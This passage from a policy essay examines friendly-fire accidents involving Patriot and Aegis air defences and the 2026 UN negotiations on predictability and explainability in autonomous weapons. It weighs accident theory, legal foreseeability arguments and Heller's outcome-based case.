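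UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reached a similar view in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). It argues that at least some autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, or would belong to larger systems that are. It adds that a failed weapon may keep running but behave very differently, so operators should not expect a failure to look like a breakdown. In 2018, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, extended the argument to artificial intelligence generally. He argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque, networked and in competition with others, so their errors can spread fast and are hard to detect in time.

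### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

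The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer classified targets partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models on sale around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent.

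The battery then sent an identification signal, to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery.

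The crew had about one minute to decide. The RAF board described the battery as "autonomous" only in the sense that it lacked its own link to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could talk to headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The Patriot needed human approval to fire at the Tornado, and the crew approved the launch within their rules for self-defence.

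The board named eight contributory factors. For several of them, it also considered what would have happened otherwise:

| If this had been different | Likely effect, according to the RAF board |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's transponder had worked | The computer would not have classified it as a missile |
| The battery had held the Mode 1 codes | The accident would have been less probable |
| The battery had had its own communications | The crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
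| The crew had delayed firing | The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| Planners had allowed for the Patriots' positions | The Tornado might have flown another route |

No single row in this table explains the deaths, which required both a transponder that failed to reply and a crew that fired hastily. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that, as in most aircraft accidents, no single cause was to blame. By contrast, DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder.

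### The Hornet, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire by themselves. On 2 April, according to Scharre, a battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. He attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, which the unusual arrangement of the Army's radars may have caused. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack.

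But the battery was in auto-fire mode, in which "ready" meant permission to engage any active threat. The operator either did not know this or had forgotten it under pressure. The Patriot fired and hit an American F/A-18C Hornet flying nearby, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Someone had taken a minute to approve the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, but in White's case no separate decision to fire remained once the operator had changed the setting.

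It is still unclear why the missile hit White's jet. Scharre suggests that the missile's seeker may have locked on to the nearest aircraft. Central Command's investigators found instead that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Ding's account may partly reconcile the two versions. He says Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles, so the supposed Iraqi missile may have been a ghost track of a real jet. Central Command's summary does little to resolve the question. It took more than 20 months to appear, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

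### One in a million

Scharre counted 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. Central Command credited the Patriots with intercepting nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Army investigators called the friendly-fire rate unacceptable.

The two shootdowns may have been rare relative to the number of chances for error. The Army had 60 Patriot batteries in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the rate was one shootdown per million. When each observation carries a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* independent observations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.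 With *p* at one in a million and *N* at two million, that chance is about 86 per cent.

Scharre treats this arithmetic as part of what makes accidents normal, and compares it to a lottery that somebody always wins. However, the arithmetic would apply equally to a very simple machine, and it does not show that engineers cannot reduce *p*. If they cut it to one in 100 million, the chance of any shootdown in the same war would fall to about 2 per cent. Perrow makes the stronger claim that engineers cannot find everything that adds to *p* in a complex system, and so cannot know when they have reached one in 100 million. The lottery comparison does not support this claim.

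### Rate, copies and time

The Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft, but Scharre is more worried about a flaw that many weapons share. Identical copies of a program can all make the same mistake at about the same time, which thousands of human gunners are very unlikely to do.

He compares weapons that could all use the same faulty radar-seeking sensor. The HARM, an American missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it can hit a wrong target only if one is in view during that time. The Harpy searches a wide area for over two and a half hours, but can destroy only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles might patrol for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

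Scharre's reasoning suggests that the number of wrong attacks is roughly *r* × *n* × *t*, though he does not write this formula himself. Here *r* is the number of wrong attacks each weapon makes per hour, *n* is the number of active weapons that share the flaw, and *t* is the time in hours until someone stops them. The weapons' ammunition limits the total.

Suppose an army has 200 loitering drones in the air, each with four missiles. An overnight update causes the drones to misidentify covered farm trailers as rocket launchers, and each drone attacks a trailer every two hours, so *r* is 0.5. After three hours, someone stops the drones.

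| Case | *r* | *n* | *t* | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 300 |
| Better testing halves the rate | 0.25 | 200 | 3 | 150 |
| Only a quarter of the drones have the update | 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 75 |
| Someone stops the drones after one hour | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 100 |

These numbers are invented, and the formula is crude. Drones over a city would meet fewer trailers than drones over farmland, so they would not all fail at the same rate. But the calculation shows that a weapon with a low average error rate can still do enormous damage in one day.

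It also shows how uncertainty adds to the harm. Suppose commanders hear of the odd strikes after 20 minutes, and recalling the drones takes 40. In between, they spend two hours trying to decide whether the drones are making an error at all, while the drones carry out 200 of the 300 wrong attacks. Even prompt and careful commanders could take this long, because some strikes that look absurd may be correct, like the one on the lorry driver who really was helping the rocket crews. An army that recalled its whole fleet after every surprising strike would get little use from it.

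A weapon that is out of control can also do harm without hitting anything, because nobody can safely move through the area until the weapon runs out of fuel or someone destroys it. Scharre credits this point to John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, and compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands.

As a safeguard, Scharre prefers to have a human approve each attack, because that person can refuse the next one after seeing a mistake. His best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 received a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

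UNIDIR doubts that people can do this reliably, since more automation often leaves them with a poorer grasp of events and makes it harder for them to intervene. The Tornado case supports this doubt. The Patriot crew included someone in Petrov's position, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and they could see little of the wider airspace. Unlike Petrov, who could draw on some knowledge of nuclear strategy, the Patriot crew had almost no information that their computer lacked.

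### Crews with good safety records

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reject Perrow's pessimism, because the Navy's submarines and carriers have good safety records despite being among the most complex and tightly coupled machines. They answer his dilemma about authority by arguing that a good crew can work under central control in routine conditions and let the most experienced person take over when something unusual happens.

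After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended something similar for the Patriot, with more operator involvement and control. The Tornado case partly supports this, because the RAF board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. Crews might have been more willing to wait if they had been trained to recognise false alarms and taught about the threats actually present in Iraq. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and Ding doubts that experience would have helped much with so little time and such poor identification data.

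He also points out that much of this research was on operations such as non-combat flying, where commanders protected safety from competing goals. Letting crews depart from procedure can also reduce safety. Before the USS John McCain's collision in 2017, her captain had become used to running the navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automatic functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards.

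### Known faults

In Ding's own reading of the 2003 shootdowns, the Army bought a system with hazards it already knew about. The Defense Science Board said the Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. Operational tests had also shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct this or teach its operators about it. Pilots knew of the danger too. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

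In the Tornado case, these facts support Ding's view more than Perrow's. The aircraft's transponder fault may have been bad luck, but the Army had already seen the other problems in exercises and tests. Scharre himself considers the identification failure and the Patriot crew's excessive trust in the system preventable.

The Hornet case fits Perrow's theory better, as Ding concedes, because the ghost tracks appeared only when several radars worked together in the field. But they may no longer have been a surprise by 2 April. In a CBS report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real or generated by the computer. He was with the battery in late March, when an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar was tracking him and fired on the radar. If crews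 were already seeing ghost tracks then, the Army had about a week to warn everyone else.

Perrow's defenders could reply that only the combination of faults has to be new. Each fault at Three Mile Island was ordinary and preventable. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test, because investigators who look hard enough will find several causes behind almost any accident.

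### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

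The Gettysburg's crew made the decision to shoot down the jet themselves, with help from Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also carried. They mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile on a night when Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at the ships. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification system had been failing intermittently, but the people on watch did not know this at the time. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced their own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar plane overhead was also having trouble. Some of those on watch believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

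The shootdown is a strong example of what Perrow described, separate problems combining at a bad moment. Other parts of the record support his critics. Senior officers told TWZ that the identification fault involved software across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. This supports Ding's emphasis on software that reaches crews with faults in it, and is also a real case of many copies sharing a flaw.

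Researchers who hope that crews can prevent such failures can point to the fact that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group it was protecting. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up when a decision looks wrong. It does not mention the faulty equipment.

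The investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Perrow's followers can accept this, because each accident may be avoidable even if it is impossible to avoid them all. Settling the matter would require years of accident records from comparable ships, with and without the new software and training.

At 11:25 p.m., a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The ship had fired its two missiles about a minute apart, and an autonomous weapon firing at that rate would have launched about five before the order came.

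## The view that a weapon nobody can explain should not be used

On the third view, nobody should use a weapon if nobody can say before launch what it will do, even if the strike later proves correct. People who hold either of the first two views instead start from a bad strike and search for the fault, or the combination of faults, behind it.

The argument has three steps:

1. The law of war requires people who plan an attack to foresee its effects on civilians and to limit them.
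2. With some weapons that rely on learned models, nobody can do this.
3. So nobody can use those weapons lawfully, whether or not a given strike was an error.

The first step rests on rules that predate learned models. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is also indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Applying these rules depends on what people can know before an attack. A commander who has no idea how many farm lorries a drone will hit cannot judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

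The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, is the best-known holder of this view. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the ICRC remains concerned that such difficulties make it hard to comply with the rules protecting civilians. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, which it proposed again in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026). That ban needs a different argument, because it would also cover weapons whose effects are fully predictable.

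Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The coalition's *Box IV* (2026), a statement to diplomats in March, argues that users control a weapon only if they adequately understand its effects in the place where they use it, and that this understanding requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

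Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of those four words at talks in Geneva on 2 September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. He argued that before an attack, a person has to judge from its anticipated effects that it will be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an attack, investigators can hold individuals to account only if they can reconstruct what the weapon did (traceability) and why (explainability).

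On this view, the strike in the lorry case was wrong even if the driver was passing firing data to the rocket crews. The law requires a commander to do what is feasible to verify a target. The grounds for this strike were radio bursts that no analyst had noticed, so nobody on the commander's staff could have checked them.

### What makes a weapon hard to predict or understand

In his 2020 study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational unpredictability. A system is technically unpredictable when its performance is inconsistent with its past performance. It can be operationally unpredictable even when it works flawlessly. For example, people outside a tunnel network can't predict which way a drone exploring it will turn, because they don't know the tunnels. Armies want autonomous systems partly for such places, so better engineering cannot remove all operational unpredictability.

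The setting therefore matters as much as the software. The lorry drone is fairly predictable for ten minutes over a fenced range, but much less so after eight hours over a market town, where it meets more kinds of vehicle and the enemy has had time to put out decoys. A model that keeps learning during the flight is even harder to predict, because the version choosing targets is no longer the one that engineers tested.

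How well a weapon can be understood depends on the person as well as the machine. An engineer with the model's weights, the full logs and a week to study them may work out why a lorry scored 0.96, but an operator with ten seconds cannot, even with a page of engineering notes.

Holland Michel asks what level of each quality is appropriate "in any given instance of use", and he considers the development, use and later assessment of a weapon separately. Engineers need enough understanding to correct a model, operators need enough to know when to intervene, and investigators need enough to reconstruct a decision. The stakes also vary between uses. A ship's crew might accept an opaque model that picks out incoming missiles over empty sea, where almost nothing else flies at three times the speed of sound. Users should require a much better understanding of a model that picks out lorries among farms.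 His study is therefore hard to cite in support of a single rule against black boxes. A workable rule has to specify how much understanding people need, who needs it and where.

### Four words in a draft

Diplomats have tried to write such a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

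The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to the ICRC's argument. It prohibits the use of these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances of use. States should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning in real time, without human intervention;
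- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself;
- test it, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand its capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

None of the four words appears in the December draft. Stop Killer Robots asked the group in March to restore them, and warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. By September, the words were back in paragraph 40(c). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also removed the qualifier "adequate" as ambiguous, and added that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. The table draws on the morning transcript and the United Nations transcript from that afternoon.

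| Position on 2 September | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep the paragraph | Pakistan, Mexico, Spain, Peru, Panama, Ukraine, Stop Killer Robots |
| Keep it, but require only "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability | Australia, Singapore, Japan, France, Türkiye, United Kingdom |
| Keep predictability and reliability as aims, but not the terms as absolute technical requirements | United Arab Emirates |
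| Accept the words only once someone has defined them | Russia |
| Replace the paragraph with testing for reliability, tied to existing law | United States |

Türkiye's delegate objected on technical grounds, saying that absolute predictability is not realistic for learning systems and that no one could guarantee it for any complex system, including one that people operate. The United States made a legal objection, arguing that the law of war contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon and that every such demand should be tied to an existing rule on attacks. It also opposed the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, which it thought unclear and already covered by other rules.

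Britain wanted to drop the word "traceable", though its delegate did not object to keeping the idea. She said that in technical usage the word refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, which is close to explainability.

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, disputed the claim that the terms had nothing to do with existing law. It argued that predictability is not a separate legal requirement, but that nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It agreed that the terms were vague and proposed putting their substance into other paragraphs, including a sentence on traceability that would ask states to keep operational logs. This seems the best of the proposals, since an inspector can check whether a log exists much more easily than whether a weapon is "traceable".

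The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. Peru praised its requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Chile regretted that explainability, the term most directly about why a weapon acts as it does, was no longer listed with them.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. As the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records, he said that the report:

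- describes which weapons it covers;
- affirms that the law of war applies to them;
- requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law;
- sets out measures to reduce risk, on the basis that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances;
- contains measures on responsibility and accountability.

His summary contains none of the four words, so it does not show whether "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" were kept on the last day. "Can be understood" is also closer to the wording the United States had proposed on 2 September than to December's "are understood". The change matters a little, because a weapon that people could understand with enough effort may still be given to a crew who do not understand it.

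The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects probably remained in the adopted text. It was in paragraph 32 on 2 September, and the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that Türkiye still listed paragraph 32 among those containing the word "must" shortly before the adoption. Türkiye added that it read every "must" as restating duties a state already had.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* cites the outlet's own September report that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. That check would have partly substituted for an explanation, since a person can look at a lorry without knowing why the drone chose it.

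### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva for five days and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

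Counts of the supporters vary with the question. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 were pressing for a binding treaty in November, opposed by the United States, Russia and Israel. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, says more than 100, and adds South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany to the opponents. Several of those governments had been willing to keep the four words in September, at least with a qualifier, so they seem to accept the standard more readily than a legal duty to meet it.

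The United States and Russia both maintain that existing law is enough. Russia explained at the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In November, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, by contrast, looked for a statement everyone could accept. The American delegation said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it would not support a binding treaty.

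According to Anews, the ICRC again called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and warned of growing risks from weapons that use AI. It regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument at the UN General Assembly in October.

Much of this dispute is about what form the rule should take. If the law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can foresee, as both sides say, a new ban on such attacks would not prohibit anything more. It would give its supporters a clearer text that weapons buyers and lawyers could apply before a war, but that text would be worth having only if someone can say what it requires.

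### Stating and checking a threshold

A threshold for predictability can be a number, such as the maximum rate at which a drone may attack harmless vehicles. Suppose engineers show the drone *n* harmless vehicles, chosen at random, and it attacks none of them. If *p* is the true rate of wrong attacks per vehicle, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they need to test the drone on about 30,000 vehicles without a wrong attack.

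The commander then multiplies the rate by the number of harmless vehicles the drone will encounter. At a rate of one in 10,000, a drone that encounters 50 on a desert track makes a wrong attack about once in 200 flights. If it encounters 5,000 around a market town, it makes a wrong attack about once every two flights. The same weapon could therefore pass in the desert but fail near the town, which is a good reason for the draft to refer to effects "in the circumstances of their use".

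States have set numerical limits of this kind before, under the same treaty. Its 1996 rules on mines allow no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. The objection that nobody can define an acceptable level of uncertainty is therefore too strong.

Mines are much easier to test, however, because a mine's timer runs in much the same way in any field, while the 30,000 vehicles have to resemble the ones the drone will meet in the war. If the enemy paints his lorries or moves his launchers into barns, the engineers have measured the wrong thing. A larger sample does not solve this problem, which is the serious part of the campaigners' warning about simulations.

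A threshold for explanation is harder to state, but engineers could still test whether an explanation meets one. They might say that the model recognises a launcher by the open ends of its tubes, predict that covering the ends will make the score collapse, and then cover them to check. An explanation has some value if it predicts the results of a hundred such changes, but very little if it fits only the pictures already taken. However, engineers will only try changes they think of, and they probably wouldn't think of the driver's radio bursts.

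### Mines and artillery

If the argument rules out every weapon with uncertain effects, it rules out too much. An unguided shell fired at long range can easily land 200 metres from its aim point, and no gunner can tell exactly where it will fall. Armies use such shells lawfully because gunners know how they scatter. A commander can draw a circle around the target, check who and what is inside it, and decide not to fire if it contains a school. In the legal sense, foreseeing an attack's effects means knowing their limits well enough to make that decision.

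A learned model's mistakes can occur anywhere in the search area rather than clustering around an aim point, because the drone flies accurately to whichever vehicle it has misjudged. The commander's circle therefore has to cover the whole area, and everyone driving through it is at some risk. He can shrink the area or shorten the flight, as the draft asks. But for the lorry drone over a busy farming district, he might have to shrink the area so much that he may as well pick the target himself.

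Mines are the more troubling comparison. A pressure mine is as explainable as a weapon can be, since anyone can understand how a footstep sets it off. But the person who buries one cannot know who will step on it or when, which is one reason most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Supporters of the foreseeability argument can accept that it excludes some older weapons, but it excludes the mine even though everyone understands how mines work.

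### Prediction without explanation

So being able to explain a weapon is not enough to foresee its effects. It may not be necessary either, since enough fair trials can make a learned model predictable even if nobody understands it. As stated, the three steps apply only to weapons whose effects people cannot foresee. Extending them to every weapon that nobody can explain requires a further premise.

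The most promising argument for this view is that conditions change in war, and only people who know why a model works can tell which changes matter. A model might, for example, learn to recognise launchers by the deep tyre tracks they leave in soft ground. It could perform superbly in spring trials and then fail at harvest time, when lorries full of grain leave tracks just as deep. If the engineers knew that the model relied on tracks, any farmer could warn them about the harvest. Without that knowledge, they can't tell that the harvest matters more than an irrelevant change, such as a new flag on the town hall.

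This premise is plausible for a long war against an enemy who studies the drone. It is much less plausible for an interceptor guarding a ship at sea, where the targets and the background change less. Engineers can also reduce the problem without examining how the model works, by restricting the drone to conditions like those in the trials and making it break off when its pictures start to look different from the ones taken there. These measures help only if somebody has recorded the conditions that matter, and probably nobody would have recorded the depth of tyre tracks.

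Critics also say that nobody can fully explain a human gunner's choices, though this does not resolve the difficulty with the harvest. A more serious objection is that a ban would also prevent the strike that was right. If the army refuses to use the drone, the driver keeps passing firing data, and the next salvo may kill people whom the drone would have saved. Supporters of a ban can reply that the army could still use the model's high score as a tip, send a patrol to stop the lorry, and find the radio before anyone burns it. That would put the patrol at risk, and the rocket crews may fire again before it arrives.

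## The view that results matter more than explanations

Supporters of the fourth view say an army should use a drone if it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers doing the same job, even if nobody can say why it picks one lorry over another. The soldiers on a patrol sent to stop the lorry would be tired and probably frightened, and soldiers also kill the wrong people.

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Kevin Jon Heller, 2023) makes the fullest case for this view. Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and keeps fear and anger out of his decisions. He thinks the weapons will eventually compare favourably with real soldiers.

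### Mistakes that everyone can explain

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, and the soldiers expected another attack. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. The commander approved an attack. An hour later, the district police reported one girl dead and four wounded, one more person than the soldiers had seen. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

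In a 2018 report for CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations, Larry Lewis attributes about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, meaning that soldiers attacked civilians they believed were military targets. Heller cites this figure alongside Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification accounted for 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both figures are from past wars, fought largely against insurgents who wore no uniform.

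Anyone can understand the soldiers' reasons for the Kunar attack without special tools, but those reasons were wrong. In the lorry case, the basis for the drone's decision was sound, though nobody could follow it. Supporters of the fourth view would prefer the drone, and it is hard to see how the clarity of the soldiers' reasons helped the girls' families.

Human explanations are also less complete than they sound. A gunner may sincerely say that he fired because he saw a rifle, without knowing how far his fear, or the attack the day before, led him to see one. Heller draws on research into anchoring (sticking too closely to a first impression), stereotyping, lack of sleep, mental overload and stress. An army that refused to use anything whose decisions it couldn't fully explain couldn't use human soldiers either.

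Ramos (2026) gives a recent example in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay that the Modern War Institute at West Point published in October. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

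Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but "AI computes; it does not judge." His own case does little to support that claim. He used his judgement, with good equipment and experienced men, and every input misled him. A machine with the same inputs might have fired too. A single incident also can't show how often a person or a machine would be wrong.

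### Heller's test

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers could. He thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities they may take decades or never pass it. Ramos also makes an exception for high altitude, open ocean and structured airspace, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

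However, the air and the sea are not as easy as this implies. Air defences on land or at sea shot down the Tornado, the Hornet, the Iranian airliner and the Super Hornet. Heller could reply that crews approved most of those shots, so human performance there is a low standard to meet.

If a machine does pass, Heller thinks it would be wrong to reject it, because that means accepting more civilian deaths. Lewis suggests that where autonomous weapons have a lower rate of mistaken attacks, using them may count as one of the "feasible precautions" that the law requires. The third view's legal argument would then apply in reverse, since an army that had the safer weapon would need to justify not using it.

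Heller still wants people to make decisions, but before the battle. He borrows the idea of "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M.L. Cummings, in which people choose a lawful target or class of targets and check that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They have time to deliberate, whereas soldiers under fire have to rely on fast, intuitive thinking, which is more prone to bias.

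Lewis's evidence partly supports this view. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved some critical work to the planning stage, such as establishing what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. But that drop also weakens Heller's claim that armies are far more likely to improve their weapons than their soldiers. Better procedures led soldiers to kill fewer civilians even though their biases remained, so the standard a machine has to meet can rise.

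More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video reported children, but the Predator crew never told the ground troops. Helicopters attacked the convoy about 12 kilometres from those troops, causing 23 civilian casualties. The hours of surveillance had failed to prevent the attack, but the pilots limited the damage by quickly deciding to stop when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

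### Who needs an explanation

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Nathan Wood, 2024) discusses techniques that make an AI system's decisions understandable to people. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, concludes that these techniques are valuable to engineers but much less so to the people who use a weapon in battle.

Many existing autonomous weapons contain no AI, and their users only need to know when the weapons work and when they don't. If a weapon uses an opaque model and operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might detect a target. That would make it too long to be useful, and shortening it might omit whatever mattered.

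Even where a person can approve or stop each attack, an explanation may not help, because a short one can mislead and a long one takes time the operator does not have. As an example of a misleading explanation, Wood cites an image classifier that gave almost the same visual explanation for calling a dog a husky and for calling it a flute. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone who can read the explanations can safely operate the weapon.

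Wood would put more effort into training a particular person with a particular system, as armies do with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but its handler learns when it will behave and when it won't. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food that definitely is. Even if he described all six to a stranger, the stranger still couldn't tell them apart.

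This is a good account of how people come to predict something they can't explain, but it only partly applies to drones. Unlike Buddy, a drone can change overnight when its model is retrained, so a handler who has spent six months learning its habits may have to start again. One handler may also be responsible for dozens of drones, and an unsupervised drone can't be called back if it starts to behave oddly after launch.

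Wood's conclusion is also closer to the third view than it first appears. He wants designers and troubleshooters to have explanations "to the greatest extent possible". With a good explanation, an engineer might have caught the model's reliance on tyre tracks before harvest time. Wood argues only against relying on explanations in the field, where he thinks predictability and a skilled handler matter more.

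### What a clean record proves

The case for an opaque weapon therefore depends heavily on its record. Under the 3/*n* limit, engineers need about 30,000 representative trials without a wrong attack to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of such attacks, *p*, is below one in 10,000. The 3 comes from approximating the chance of *n* clean trials as e^(−*np*), which is 5 per cent when *np* is 2.996.

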